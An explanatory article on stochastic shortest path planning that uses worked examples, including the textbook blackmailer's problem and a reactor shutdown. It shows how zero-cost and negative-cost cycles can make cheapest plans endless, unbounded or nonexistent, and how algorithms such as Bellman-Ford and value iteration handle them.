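# Why zero-cost and negative-cost actions can make the cheapest plan endless

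## Costs, plans and the ways a cheapest plan can fail to be finite

Automated planning, a part of artificial intelligence and operations research, computes courses of action, or plans, such as a route for a delivery robot or the order of steps in a repair. Many planners assign a cost to every action and search for the plan with the smallest total. If every action has a positive cost, idle steps increase the total, and the cheapest plan for reaching a goal is finite. But if some actions cost nothing or bring a gain, the plan with the smallest total may go on forever, or there may be no smallest total. A cheapest plan can fail to be finite in several ways, which have different causes.

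### States, actions and expected cost

A state describes how things stand at one moment. Actions lead from one state to another, with certainty or with given probabilities, and the action cost is the number a planner adds to its total each time it takes the action. A negative cost is a gain. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (2011), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, a survey of the field, allow costs of both signs and subtract them from rewards, so a reward of 3 is equivalent to a cost of −3. The process stops when it reaches a goal state, and the planner adds no further costs.

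A plan is a fixed sequence of actions from a starting state. If the planner knows that state and every action has one certain result, a plan is enough. If results are uncertain, a fixed sequence may fail, and the planner needs a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Kolobov (2013), in *Scalable Methods and Expressive Models for Planning Under Uncertainty*, classifies policies by whether they can depend on the whole history so far, the state and the time, or the state alone. A policy that depends only on the state is called stationary. It gives the same action every time a state recurs, so it cannot be used to go round a loop three times and then leave, because that would require counting.

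A classical planner accepts any plan that reaches the goal, while a decision-theoretic planner weighs the worth of each outcome, and the cost of getting there, by the outcome's probability. Blythe (1999), in *An Overview of Planning Under Uncertainty*, gives the example of moving kitchen china to a new apartment. Driving with the china loose in the car leaves it whole with probability 0.7. Packing it first raises that to 0.95, but there is only time to pack and move half. Blythe sets the worth of moving everything unbroken at 10, of moving half unbroken at 6, of any breakage at −100, and of staying put at 0. Driving with loose china then has an expected worth of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 100 = −23. Packing and moving half has an expected worth of 0.95 × 6 − 0.05 × 100 = 0.7, slightly better than doing nothing. If packing were a little less reliable, the best plan would be to leave the china where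 it was. A decision-theoretic planner can therefore leave a goal unreached because doing nothing has a higher expected worth, which matters for one of the cases below.

With costs in place of worth, the quantity to minimise is the expected total cost: the probability-weighted sum of all action costs until the process stops. Nothing here shrinks the cost of later steps (the usual device for that is a discount factor, a number below one that multiplies each later step's cost again). The problem of reaching a goal state at least expected total cost when actions have uncertain outcomes goes by the name of the stochastic shortest path problem. *Risk-Aware Motion Planning and Control under Unknown Dynamics with Hybrid Observations* (2026) sets it up in the usual way, with a goal that the process never leaves and that adds no cost, and with the Bellman equation for the optimal cost J* of each state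 s other than the goal:

J*(s) = min over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [ c(s, a, s′) + J*(s′) ]

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, c is the cost of that step, and the sum runs over all next states. J*(s) is the minimum, over all actions, of the immediate cost plus the expected optimal cost of what follows. At the goal, J* is zero.

Boutilier and colleagues imagine an office robot whose attempts to move to the next location succeed 90% of the time and otherwise leave it where it was. Suppose each attempt costs 1 and the next location is the goal. If J is the expected cost of reaching the goal, the Bellman equation is J = 1 + 0.1 × J, because one attempt in ten leaves the robot where it started, so J = 1/0.9, or about 1.11. No fixed number of attempts is guaranteed to be enough, but the chance that the robot fails n times in a row is 0.1 to the power n,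 which approaches zero as n grows, so the robot reaches the goal with probability one. A policy that does this from every state is called proper, and any other policy is improper. Under uncertainty, then, a "finite" solution means a proper policy, even though the number of steps it takes may have no fixed maximum.

Comparing a policy that never stops with other policies requires a definition of its total cost. Bertsekas and Yu (2013), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problems Under Weak Conditions*, use the limit of the expected cost of the first N steps as N grows. If there is no limit, they use the highest level to which the expected cost keeps returning. For example, a cycle (a series of actions that returns to its starting state) with two steps costing 1 and −1 has running totals that alternate between 1 and 0, so its total cost is 1. They then distinguish two optimal costs. J* is the lowest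 expected total cost over all policies, including those that never stop, and Ĵ is the lowest over proper policies only. When the two differ, requiring the policy to stop raises the lowest achievable cost.

### One state, two actions

Bertsekas and Yu reduce the problem to a single state and a goal. One action loops back to the same state at cost a, and the other leads to the goal at cost b. Both actions have certain outcomes, so it is enough to consider plans. A plan either loops k times and then exits, for a total cost of ka + b, or loops forever. Different values of a and b give quite different problems.

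| a | b | k loops, then leaving | Looping for ever | J* | What attains J* | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 + k | +∞ | 5 | Leaving at once | Nothing |
| −1 | 5 | 5 − k | −∞ | −∞ | No plan that ends | The cost has no lower limit |
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | Only looping for ever | The optimum is finite, but attaining it means never stopping |
| 0 | −5 | −5 | 0 | −5 | Leaving, after any number of loops | Equally cheap plans exist at every length |

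With a = 1 and b = 5 every loop is a waste. The best policy leaves at once and pays 5.

If the loop costs −1 instead, it becomes a negative-cost cycle, one whose costs sum to less than zero. Leaving at once still costs 5, but leaving after one loop costs 4, after five loops 0, and after a hundred loops −95. Any plan that ends can be made cheaper by adding one more loop before the exit, so no plan that ends is the cheapest, and the endless loop has a total cost of minus infinity. Raising the cost of the exit does not change this. If b costs five million, the total reaches zero after five million loops, and each further loop lowers it by 1.

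A total cost of minus infinity also doesn't help in choosing between policies. Kolobov points out that if every action brings at least some fixed gain, and there are infinitely many steps with no discounting, then all policies have infinite value and the criterion cannot tell them apart. If the example had a second loop that gained 1,000 a round, looping forever on either would give a total of minus infinity, although anyone would prefer the second. Ĵ also depends on which policies are allowed. Bertsekas and Yu count only stationary policies as proper, and the only stationary policy that stops is the one that leaves immediately, so by their definition Ĵ is 5. If policies may count their loops before leaving, the costs of policies that stop have no lower bound either.

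With a = 0 and b = 5, the loop becomes a zero-cost cycle, one whose costs sum to exactly zero. Every plan that ends costs 5, however many times it loops first, while looping forever costs nothing, so J* is 0 and Ĵ is 5. Both values are finite and attained, so an optimal policy exists, but it never reaches the goal. *Convex duality for stochastic shortest path problems in known and unknown environments* (2022) describes the general case, in which a process that enters a zero-cost region under such a policy stays there and never reaches the goal. The difficulty also affects the design of learning algorithms. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path with a Generative Model* (2026) treats problems whose minimum cost is zero separately from those with strictly positive costs, because with a zero minimum the optimal policy may not be proper.

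Whether the planner is wrong to idle depends on whether it has to reach the goal, which the costs don't specify. If finishing is optional, idling is correct, because the exit costs 5 and brings no benefit. If finishing is the purpose, the problem as written is incomplete, because the costs include no value for reaching the goal and a planner that minimises them will not take the exit. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so whoever poses the problem has to choose between J* and Ĵ.

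Suppose instead that the loop costs a = 0 and the exit costs b = −5, so that leaving brings a gain. Looping for ever has a total cost of 0, which is worse than leaving, but leaving at once and leaving after a thousand loops both cost −5. A finite optimal plan exists, and a planner comparing whole plans could take the shortest, but an agent that decides step by step may never leave. With J = −5 in the Bellman equation, the two actions tie, because the loop costs 0 now and −5 later, while the exit costs −5 now. If the agent breaks every tie in favour of the loop, it never collects the 5. Each of its choices passes the equation's test for optimality, yet the resulting policy is strictly worse than leaving. Such ties are also why standard algorithms can stop at a wrong answer or switch back and forth, even on a problem this small.

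### The blackmailer's problem

In the one-state example, the course of action with the runaway gain never stops. There are also problems in which every stationary policy stops with probability one and has a finite expected cost, yet for each policy there is a better one.

The classic illustration is the blackmailer's problem. A blackmailer demands an amount u, where 0 < u ≤ 1, from a victim who has so far always paid. The demand has a cost of −u, which is a gain of u. With probability u², the victim then refuses for good and the process ends; otherwise the blackmailer can make another demand. A larger demand gains more but is more likely to end the process.

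Suppose the blackmailer demands the same u every time. MIT OpenCourseWare's *6.231 Dynamic Programming Lecture 17* gets the expected total cost J in two lines. Each round costs −u and leads with probability 1 − u² back to the same position, so

J = −u + (1 − u²) × J, and therefore J = −1/u.

Counting rounds gives the same result. The victim refuses with probability u² in each round, so a refusal takes 1/u² rounds on average. Each round brings in u, for an expected total gain of 1/u. A demand of 1 ends the process after one round, at a cost of −1. With u = 0.1, the refusal comes after 100 rounds on average and the expected cost is −10. With u = 0.01, it takes 10,000 rounds and the expected cost is −100. The blackmailer can always do better by halving the demand. A demand of zero is not allowed, and it would be useless anyway because the victim would never refuse and the blackmailer would never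 receive anything.

The blackmailer example differs from the negative-cost cycle in its set of actions. The one-state example has two actions, and repeating a single loop produces the unlimited gain. The blackmailer has infinitely many demands to choose from, with no smallest one. If the currency had a smallest unit of 0.01, the failure would not occur, because demanding that unit every time would be the best policy, at a cost of −100.

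The MIT lecture describes a blackmailer who asks for less each round, for example 1/4 divided by the number of the round (1/4, 1/8, 1/12 and so on). These demands add up to an infinite sum, while the chances of refusal (1/16, 1/64, 1/144 and so on) fall so fast that the victim keeps paying forever with a probability of about 0.9. The expected cost is minus infinity, so this policy is optimal, although it usually never ends. Every stationary policy, in which the blackmailer demands the same amount each round, can be improved on, so none is optimal. A policy that changes with time avoids this problem only by giving up the certainty of stopping.

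An optimal policy can be missing even when the total cost has a lower limit, unlike in the blackmailer's problem. A second example from Bertsekas and Yu shows this. In the first state, the agent picks a number u from 0 to 1, inclusive, at a cost of u. With probability √u it moves to a second state; otherwise it stays and picks again. From the second state it goes to the goal at a cost of −1. A fixed u above zero gives an expected total of √u − 1, for example −0.9 for u = 0.01 and −0.99 for u = 0.0001. The totals approach −1 but never go below it. No policy attains −1, because any chance of reaching the second state requires a positive cost first. Picking u = 0 every time avoids that cost but keeps the agent in the first state forever, at a total of 0 (the paper prints 1, which is an error by its own numbers). So as u shrinks toward 0, the policies keep improving and each one eventually stops,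 but the limiting policy, u = 0, never stops and is worse than all of them.

Fixed plans can show a similar pattern when an action is free. Boutilier and colleagues remark that if a planner maximises the probability of reaching its goal but cannot fully observe the state, the optimal plan may have infinite length. Suppose the office robot is trying to reach the last room on the corridor, has no sensor to tell it whether it has arrived, and does no harm by trying again after arrival. One attempt succeeds with probability 0.9, two attempts with 0.99, and three with 0.999. If attempts are free, adding one more attempt improves any finite plan, and only the endless sequence reaches a probability of one. A sensor would solve this by letting a policy stop on arrival, and so would a cost for each attempt. If each attempt costs 1 and reaching the room is worth 100, the second attempt adds 9 to the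 expected worth and the third adds only 0.9, so the best plan is to try twice.

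## Loops that lower the total cost

In the one-state example, the loop was a single action, so a negative-cost action was also a negative-cost cycle. In larger problems, the two usually differ. For example, handing in an empty crate for a deposit of 2 is an action with a cost of −2, but the driver needs another crate to collect the deposit again. Repeating the action keeps lowering the total only if the driver can get each new crate for less than 2.

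A cycle therefore causes trouble only if its costs sum to less than zero, the agent can reach it from the start, and the agent can reach the goal from it. The last condition applies only when every plan must end at the goal, since no acceptable plan can then enter a dead end, a place from which the goal can't be reached. If plans may run forever, the agent can enter a dead end that contains such a cycle and repeat it endlessly, lowering the total cost each time. J* is then minus infinity, even though the cheapest plan that reaches the goal may be finite.

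### Cutting loops out of a plan

When every action has one certain result, the problem is a graph, with states as nodes and actions as arrows that carry costs. Suppose the graph is finite, with n states including the goal, and has no harmful negative-cost cycle. If a plan that reaches the goal visits some state twice, the actions between the two visits form a cycle. Deleting them leaves a plan that still leads from the start to the goal. The total cost falls by the cost of the cycle, or stays the same if the cycle costs zero. Repeating this eventually gives a plan that visits no state twice.

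Every plan can thus be cut down to a loop-free plan that costs no more. A loop-free plan has at most n − 1 actions, and a finite graph has finitely many such plans, so one of them is the cheapest. No plan that reaches the goal costs less than this one, though plans with loops may cost the same if their loops cost nothing.

If a harmful cycle exists, no plan that reaches the goal is the cheapest, for the same reason as in the one-state example. A planner could forbid repeated states, but that would change the problem. If the goal can be reached in a finite graph, a cheapest plan for reaching it exists exactly when there is no harmful cycle. With infinitely many actions, there may be no cheapest plan even without such a cycle, much as the blackmailer has no best fixed demand.

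### Finding a negative cycle

The crate example makes a four-node graph. The driver begins at S and has to complete a delivery, G, by way of a depot. A is the state of being at the depot with an empty crate, and B is the state of being there without one. The actions are:

- S to A, a detour that picks up an empty crate, at a cost of 4
- S to B, the direct road, at a cost of 3
- A to B, handing in the crate, at a cost of −2
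- B to A, buying a crate, at a cost of 3
- B to G, the last leg, at a cost of 5

Handing in a crate earns 2 and buying one costs 3, so the cycle from A to B and back costs −2 + 3 = 1 and isn't worth repeating. The best plan is to take the detour, hand in the crate and make the delivery, which costs 4 − 2 + 5 = 7, compared with 8 for the direct road. If the price of a crate falls to 1, the cycle costs −2 + 1 = −1, and the driver can repeat it forever, lowering the total cost by 1 each time.

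The Bellman–Ford algorithm, which Richard Bellman and Lester Ford published separately in the 1950s, handles both versions. For each state, it stores the lowest cost found so far for getting there from the start. This number is initially 0 for the start and infinity for every other state. In each round, the algorithm checks every arrow and lowers the number at the arrow's head if going to its tail and then along the arrow costs less. If each round uses only the numbers from the round before, then after i rounds a state's number is the cost of the cheapest route to it with at most i actions.

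| Round | A (crate costs 3) | B (crate costs 3) | G (crate costs 3) | A (crate costs 1) | B (crate costs 1) | G (crate costs 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | ∞ | 4 | 3 | ∞ |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

With the crate at 3, the numbers settle by round 3. With the crate at 1, B improves from 2 to 1 in round 4, which proves that a negative cycle exists. The graph has four states, so a route with four actions makes five visits and must repeat a state. Here the route is S, A, B, A, B. Removing the loop leaves a route with fewer actions, which must cost more, because the four-action route costs less than every route with fewer actions. The loop therefore has a negative cost. The same reasoning applies to an improvement in round n of any graph with n states.

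If nothing improves in round n, no negative cycle is reachable from the start. For each arrow on a reachable cycle, the number at the head is then at most the number at the tail plus the arrow's cost. When we add these inequalities around the cycle, each state's number appears once on each side and cancels, so the cycle's total cost must be at least zero.

When the algorithm runs from the start state, it also reports negative cycles in dead ends. If only plans that end at the goal count, the planner should first delete every state from which the goal can't be reached.

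### Removing negative costs without changing any cycle

Donald Johnson published a method in 1977 that shows how little a negative cost means by itself. It begins by adding an extra state with a free arrow to every other state, and runs Bellman–Ford from there. This gives each state v a number h(v), the lowest cost of getting to v from the extra state, which is never above zero. If there is no negative cycle, Johnson's method then replaces the cost c of each arrow from u to v with

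c + h(u) − h(v).

The new cost can't be negative, because one way to reach v is to go to u and follow the arrow, so h(v) is at most h(u) + c. In the crate graph, when a crate costs 3, h is −2 at B and 0 at the other states. The new cost is −2 + 0 + 2 = 0 for handing in a crate and 3 − 2 − 0 = 1 for buying one. It is 5 for the direct road, 3 for the last leg and still 4 for the detour.

Around any cycle, each state's h is added once and subtracted once, so the cycle's total cost stays the same. Buying a crate and handing it in still costs 1 in total. Along any route from S to G, the h terms cancel except for h(S) − h(G). This difference is the same for every route, so the routes' ranking doesn't change either. Reward shaping in reinforcement learning relies on the same cancellation.

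Adding a constant to every cost would also remove the negative costs, but it penalises plans with more actions. If we add 2 to each action, the detour costs 13 and the direct road 12, so the direct road wrongly becomes the cheaper plan. Johnson's change avoids this error, and for the same reason it can't repair a negative cycle. A cycle that sums to −1 before the change still sums to −1 afterwards, so at least one of its arrows must still have a negative cost.

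### Loops with uncertain outcomes

When outcomes are uncertain, an improvement in round n no longer proves that there is a negative-cost loop. *The Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (Guillot and Stauffer, 2017) extends Bellman–Ford to this case by adding a high-cost emergency exit from every state to the goal. Round k then gives the lowest expected cost among policies that finish within k steps. For the office robot whose attempts cost 1 and succeed 90% of the time, an exit cost of 10 gives successive costs of 10, 2, 1.2, 1.12, 1.112 and so on, approaching about 1.11. The cost improves in every round even though there are only two states and no action has a negative cost.

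The notion of a cycle needs changing too, because an action may return the agent to its starting state on some occasions and not on others. Guillot and Stauffer describe a loop by how often the agent uses each action. A transition cycle gives every action a a number x(a), zero or more, such that at every state s other than the goal

Σ x(a) over the actions available in s = Σ P(s | a) × x(a) over all actions.

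The left side is how often the agent leaves s, and the right side is how often it arrives there. The cost of the transition cycle is the sum of c(a) × x(a). No action with x(a) > 0 can have a chance of reaching the goal, because total arrivals at the remaining states would then be less than total departures, and the equations couldn't all hold. If all outcomes are certain, the equations describe a flow around the graph, and an ordinary cycle is the case where x = 1 for each action in the cycle and x = 0 for all others.

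Suppose the driver at the depot can take a casual job before the last leg. Accepting costs nothing. Three times in ten the customer pays, and the return to the depot has a cost of −5. Seven times in ten the customer isn't there, and the return costs 2. If the driver accepts once per circuit, x is 1 for accepting, 0.3 for the paid return and 0.7 for the unpaid one. The transition cycle costs

0.3 × (−5) + 0.7 × 2 = −0.1.

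The loop counts as negative although most circuits lose money. If the unpaid return costs 3 instead, the total becomes −1.5 + 2.1 = 0.6, and the loop is no longer worth repeating. Bellman–Ford would still find a negative cycle in the graph, because one circuit costs −5, but the driver can't choose that circuit, since he controls only whether to accept the job and not whether he gets paid.

Removing transition cycles from a policy is the counterpart of cutting loops out of a plan. A driver who takes two jobs and then makes the last leg has an expected cost of 5 − 0.2 = 4.8 from the depot, where 5 is the cost of leaving at once and −0.2 is the cost of two transition cycles. Guillot and Stauffer prove that if a policy's expected number of actions is finite, its action counts can be split into a weighted mixture of stationary policies that reach the goal and a transition cycle. If no transition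 cycle has a negative cost, dropping the cycle never raises the policy's cost. This is the main step towards their theorem that an optimal stationary policy exists.

Guillot and Stauffer test for a negative transition cycle with linear programming, the standard method for minimising a sum under linear equations and inequalities. Doubling every x doubles the cost, so only its sign matters, and the x values can be required to add up to 1. Each x(a) is then the share of steps on which the agent takes action a, and the cost of the transition cycle is the average cost per step. A circuit with a casual job has two steps, accepting and returning, so its average is −0.05.

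### The average cost per step

The states and actions of such a loop form one or more end components. An end component is a set of states, with chosen actions, in which an agent can stay forever and move from any state to any other. *Stochastic Shortest Paths and Weight-Bounded Properties in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Dubslaff and colleagues, 2018) classifies end components by how an agent inside can make the running total behave. The classification depends largely on the lowest average cost per step that any policy can achieve in the component. This minimum is the same from every starting state in the component, and some stationary policy achieves it.

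If the lowest average is negative, the agent can drive the running total to minus infinity with probability one. Luck matters less as the steps add up, because the expected total grows in size with the number of steps, while the standard deviation grows only with its square root. After 5,000 casual jobs, the driver's expected total is −500, with a standard deviation of about 227. After 500,000 jobs, the expected total is −50,000, with a standard deviation of only about 2,270. If the lowest average is positive, every policy that stays in the component sends the total to plus infinity.

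A lowest average of zero doesn't settle the matter. With certain outcomes it would, since a cycle has a negative average exactly when it has a negative total. With chance involved, two quite different loops can average zero. In one, the driver buys a crate for 2 and hands it in for 2, and the running total never goes beyond a fixed range. In the other, the driver tosses a fair coin, at a cost of 1 for heads and −1 for tails. The total then wanders without drift, and with probability one it eventually passes every level in both directions. Baier and colleagues call the loop with the crate a zero end component and the coin toss a gambling one. Restated for costs, their classification looks like this:

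| Lowest average cost per step | Kind of end component | What the agent can do with the running total | Lowest expected cost of stopping, by Baier and colleagues' definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below zero | Pumping | Send it to minus infinity for good | No lower limit |
| Zero | Gambling | Make it pass every level, down and up | No lower limit |
| Zero | Not gambling, but contains a zero end component | Keep it within a fixed range | Finite |
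| Above zero | Neither | Nothing but let it rise | Finite |

The last column assumes that the goal is within reach and that the problem has no other end component of a worse kind.

Baier and colleagues distinguish the two zero cases by taking a stationary policy with an average cost of zero and checking the cycles in a group of states that it keeps revisiting. If even one cycle has a nonzero total, the group is gambling, because the average can be zero only if other cycles have totals of the opposite sign. If every cycle sums to zero, the algorithm rewires the group to remove the loop, preserving the costs of routes that pass through, and tests what is left. Each rewiring reduces the number of actions by one, so the algorithm eventually stops. It runs in time polynomial in the size of the problem.

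Their main result for shortest paths is that the lowest expected cost of reaching the goal is finite exactly when no end component is pumping or gambling. They assume that the agent can reach every state from the start and the goal from every state. Even a small chance of reaching a harmful component leaves the expected cost with no lower bound. The proof uses a policy that heads for the component, stays there until the running total is −R or lower, and then goes to the goal. If the policy reaches the component with probability 0.01, and the trip from there to the goal costs 50 on average, then with R at one million the runs that reach it contribute about −10,000 to the expected cost. A larger R lowers it further.

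### A fair gamble

The gambling case is more complicated than the table suggests. Suppose an agent can toss the fair coin as often as it likes and can leave for the goal at any time at zero cost. Its policy is to leave as soon as it is ahead by k, at a running total of −k. If it also gave up on falling m behind, its chance of getting k ahead first would be m/(m + k). For k = 10 and m = 1,000 that is about 0.99, and it approaches one as m grows. An agent that never gives up therefore reaches the goal with probability one, always at a cost of exactly −k. Since k can be as large as we like, the total cost when the agent stops appears to have no lower limit.

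Yet each toss has an expected cost of zero, whatever happened before it, and there are no costs after leaving. The expected total cost after any fixed number of tosses is therefore 0. The following shows how both facts can be true for k = 1.

| Tosses allowed so far | Chance of having left, at a cost of −1 | Chance of still playing | Average running total if still playing | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
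| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 1.67 | 0 |
| 99 | 0.920 | 0.080 | 11.6 | 0 |
| 9,999 | 0.992 | 0.008 | 124 | 0 |

As play continues, fewer agents remain, and their average debt grows just fast enough to balance the gains of all the agents that have left.

Whether the problem is unbounded depends on whether we average costs before or after the runs finish. Baier and colleagues follow each run to its end and then average the final totals. Every run ends at −k, so the policy costs −k, and the lowest cost over all k is minus infinity. Bertsekas and Yu average the costs up to step N over all runs, then let N grow. These averages are all 0, so the policy costs 0, the same as leaving at once, and J* is 0. As N grows, fewer runs remain unfinished, but their positive totals still offset the −k of the finished runs. Averaging only final totals leaves out this offset.

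Guillot and Stauffer also count the problem as bounded, because the toss has an expected cost of zero and so creates no negative transition cycle. They call a policy proper only if the expected number of actions is finite, which is stricter than reaching the goal with probability one. Waiting to be ahead fails this condition because the chance of still playing after N tosses shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, and the expected number of tosses is the sum of these chances, which is infinite. If the expected number of tosses were finite, the expected total cost would be that number times the average cost of a toss, and would therefore be zero. So the two papers don't contradict each other, although one finds an optimal policy and the other finds none.

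The two orders can disagree even without a clever stopping rule. *Multiplicative Rewards in Markovian Models* (Baier, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with no choices, in which rewards multiply instead of adding up. Each round multiplies the total by 2 or by 1/3 with equal chances, so the expected total grows by a factor of 7/6 a round and is about 22 after 20 rounds. But a 20-round run with ten of each factor ends at about 0.017, and the total approaches zero with probability one. Taking the expectation before the limit therefore gives infinity, while taking the limit first gives zero.

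For a planner with limited means, Bertsekas and Yu's order gives the more useful answer in the coin game. If the agent aims to be 10 ahead but has to quit when it is 1,000 behind, it wins 10 with a probability of about 0.99 and loses 1,000 with a probability of about 0.01. With the unrounded probabilities, its expected gain is exactly zero. A deadline also makes the expected gain zero. The casual job is still profitable on average under a deadline, since 100 jobs have an expected cost of −10.

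The two loops also require different policies. A driver can exploit the casual job without any memory by leaving with probability 0.001 after each job. This gives 1,000 jobs on average and an expected gain of 100, and a smaller probability of leaving gives a larger expected gain. In the coin game, the agent has to track a debt with no upper limit. Baier and colleagues note that no finite-memory policy can guarantee reaching the goal at every chosen level of gain in this kind of gamble. A finite-memory policy that is certain to stop also has a finite expected number of tosses, so its expected cost is zero under either order.

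## Loops that cost nothing

Repeating a zero-cost cycle can't lower the total cost, but it lets an agent put off a high-cost last step forever. This is why J* is 0 and Ĵ is 5 in the one-state example with a zero-cost loop and an exit that costs 5.

Bertsekas and Yu prove that the two optimal costs are equal if J* is finite and Ĵ is at most zero at every state. An agent that has followed a never-ending policy for N steps can then finish from wherever it is at an expected cost of at most zero, so finishing doesn't raise the total. When J* is finite, J* and Ĵ can therefore differ only if finishing has a positive expected cost from at least one state.

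A large enough reward for reaching the goal would make the optimal plan one that reaches it. In the one-state example, any reward above 5 makes leaving the optimal choice. In a realistic problem, the necessary amount can be hard to work out, as Kolobov, Mausam and colleagues (2011) point out in *Heuristic Search for Generalized Stochastic Shortest Path MDPs*. (MDPs, or Markov decision processes, are problems with states, actions and outcome probabilities.) Kolobov and colleagues instead define the optimum as the best policy among those that reach the goal. They defend this definition by arguing that a high enough reward would lead to the same policy. That is true, but it justifies the definition only where reaching the goal is worth that much.

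### Shutting down a reactor

Free loops cause trouble even where J* and Ĵ are equal. Kolobov and colleagues give the example of powering down a nuclear reactor. The costs of inserting a control rod or adjusting the coolant are difficult to estimate, and the penalty for a failed shutdown is even harder to estimate. So the planner treats all actions as free and counts success as a gain of 1, which makes the expected total gain equal to the probability of success. Inserting the control rods and raising them again is then a loop that costs nothing.

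*Convex duality for stochastic shortest path problems in known and unknown environments* says that such loops may be unrealistic, since real actions usually take at least some time. In the reactor problem, however, the zero costs are deliberate, because if each step had a positive cost, the planner might choose a shorter procedure with a lower probability of success.

A two-state version shows what goes wrong. When the rods are in, the operators can attempt the final shutdown, which succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise ends the process with no gain. When the rods are out, they can only insert them. With success as a cost of −1, the Bellman equation is

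J(in) = min( J(out), −0.9 ) and J(out) = J(in).

The correct value is −0.9 for both states, but −1 for both, which would mean certain success, also satisfies the equation. The value with the rods in is −1 only because the value with the rods out is −1, and vice versa, although no attempt has more than a 90% chance of success. A planner that relied on these values would prefer moving the rods, at −1, to attempting the shutdown, at −0.9, and would never shut the reactor down.

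### Value iteration depends on the starting guess

Value iteration begins with a guess for each state's cost and applies the Bellman equation repeatedly as an update until the numbers stop changing. In the one-state example with a free loop and an exit costing 5, the update is

new J = min( 0 + J, 5 ).

Every number up to 5 satisfies J = min(J, 5), so the algorithm stops at once if the guess is 5 or lower. If the guess is higher, the first round brings it down to 5. The table compares this with a loop that costs 1.

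| Starting guess | Final number if the loop is free | What that number means | Final number if the loop costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | Ĵ, the cost of leaving | 5, after 1 round |
| 5 | 5 | Ĵ, the cost of leaving | 5, at once |
| 3 | 3 | Not the cost of any stationary policy | 5, after 2 rounds |
| 0 | 0 | J*, the cost of looping forever | 5, after 5 rounds |
| −40 | −40 | Not the cost of any policy | 5, after 45 rounds |

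When the loop has a positive cost, each round adds that cost to a guess that is too low, until the guess reaches 5. A smaller cost takes more rounds. At 0.01 per round, the guess needs 500 rounds to rise from 0 to 5. When the cost is zero, each round leaves the guess unchanged, so it stays too low.

Guesses that are too high don't have this problem. Bertsekas and Yu assume that J* is finite, that at least one proper policy exists, and that each state has finitely many actions or a suitably well-behaved infinite set of them. Under these conditions, Ĵ is the largest solution of the Bellman equation, and value iteration converges to it from any guess at or above it, such as the cost of any proper policy. If no action has a negative cost, J* is the smallest nonnegative solution, and value iteration finds it by starting from zero. So a planner can compute either Ĵ or J*, but it has to start from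 a guess that leads to the intended one.

Starting high isn't always practical, because value iteration stores a number for every state and runs out of memory on large problems. Heuristic search planners save memory by starting with optimistic guesses, which never overstate a state's cost. They can ignore a state if its cost is too high even on an optimistic guess. But with free loops, an optimistic guess can already be a false solution. For problems like the reactor, the obvious optimistic guess is that success is certain, which is the false solution in the two-state version.

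### Policy iteration and ties

Policy iteration, the other standard algorithm, starts with a policy and calculates its cost from each state. It then chooses the cheapest action in each state given those costs, and repeats both steps until the policy stops changing.

If leaving costs 5 and looping costs nothing, an algorithm that starts with the policy of leaving gives the state a cost of 5. Looping once and then leaving also costs 5, so the two actions tie. If the algorithm keeps its current action in a tie, it stops with the policy of leaving, although looping forever would cost 0.

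With an exit cost of −5, leaving is the only optimal stationary policy, but the actions tie again, at −5. If the algorithm switches to the loop, it next calculates that looping forever costs 0. Since leaving costs less, the algorithm switches back, reaches the same tie, and may keep alternating forever.

Neither way of breaking ties finds J* in both problems. Keeping the current action works when the exit costs −5 but can leave the algorithm stuck when it costs 5, while switching has the opposite result. Finding Ĵ is easier, because the algorithm can start with leaving and keep the current action in every tie. Bertsekas and Yu note that the right rule may not be obvious in larger problems.

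Lee and Ryu (2025), in *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs*, find a related problem with methods that adjust action probabilities in small steps. They are interested in undiscounted totals because reinforcement learning often uses them to train large language models. Their example has two zero-cost loops, one whose exit costs 1 and one whose exit gains 1, so it combines the two problems above on a smaller scale.

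Suppose the agent leaves with probability q at every step and the exit costs 5. If q is above zero, even one in a million, the agent eventually leaves and the expected cost is 5. At q = 0, the expected cost drops to 0. Small changes to q don't reveal this drop. Lee and Ryu prove that if all totals are finite, such jumps don't occur among policies that give every action a positive probability, and they restrict their methods to those policies. In this example, their methods therefore find Ĵ and miss J*. They also show that the restriction loses nothing when no action has a positive cost.

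### Permanent and transient traps

Kolobov and colleagues combine several of these difficulties in an example with six states: a start s0, a goal g, and two pairs of states with free loops. In costs instead of rewards, the actions are:

- from s0 to the pair s1 and s2, at a cost of −2
- from s0 to the pair s3 and s4, at a cost of −0.5
- back and forth between s1 and s2, or between s3 and s4, at no cost
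- from s4 to the goal, at a cost of 1

The only path to the goal goes through s3 and s4, at a total cost of −0.5 + 1 = 0.5. Entering the other pair and staying there costs −2, so J* at the start is −2, and reaching the goal would be the better choice only if it earned a reward of more than 2.5. Kolobov and colleagues want a policy that reaches the goal. They require it to do so only when it starts from s0, since no policy can reach the goal from s1 or s2.

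All three columns of numbers below satisfy the Bellman equation, but only the first is correct for a planner that has to reach the goal.

| State | Lowest cost of reaching the goal | False solution | False solution with s1 and s2 corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | 0.5 | −4 | −1.5 |
| s1 and s2 | ∞ | −2 | ∞ |
| s3 and s4 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| g | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Kolobov and colleagues call a group of states a trap if it doesn't contain the goal, the agent can move between any two of its states, and no action that currently looks best leads out of it. States s1 and s2 form a permanent trap, because no action at all leads out. The correct cost of both states is infinite, but the update only swaps their numbers, so both stay at −2.

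The pair s3 and s4 is a transient trap. It has an exit, but under the false solution leaving costs 1 while staying appears to cost −1. Correcting the permanent trap doesn't fix this one. As the last column shows, the value at s0 rises from −4 to −1.5 and stops there, 2 below the correct value.

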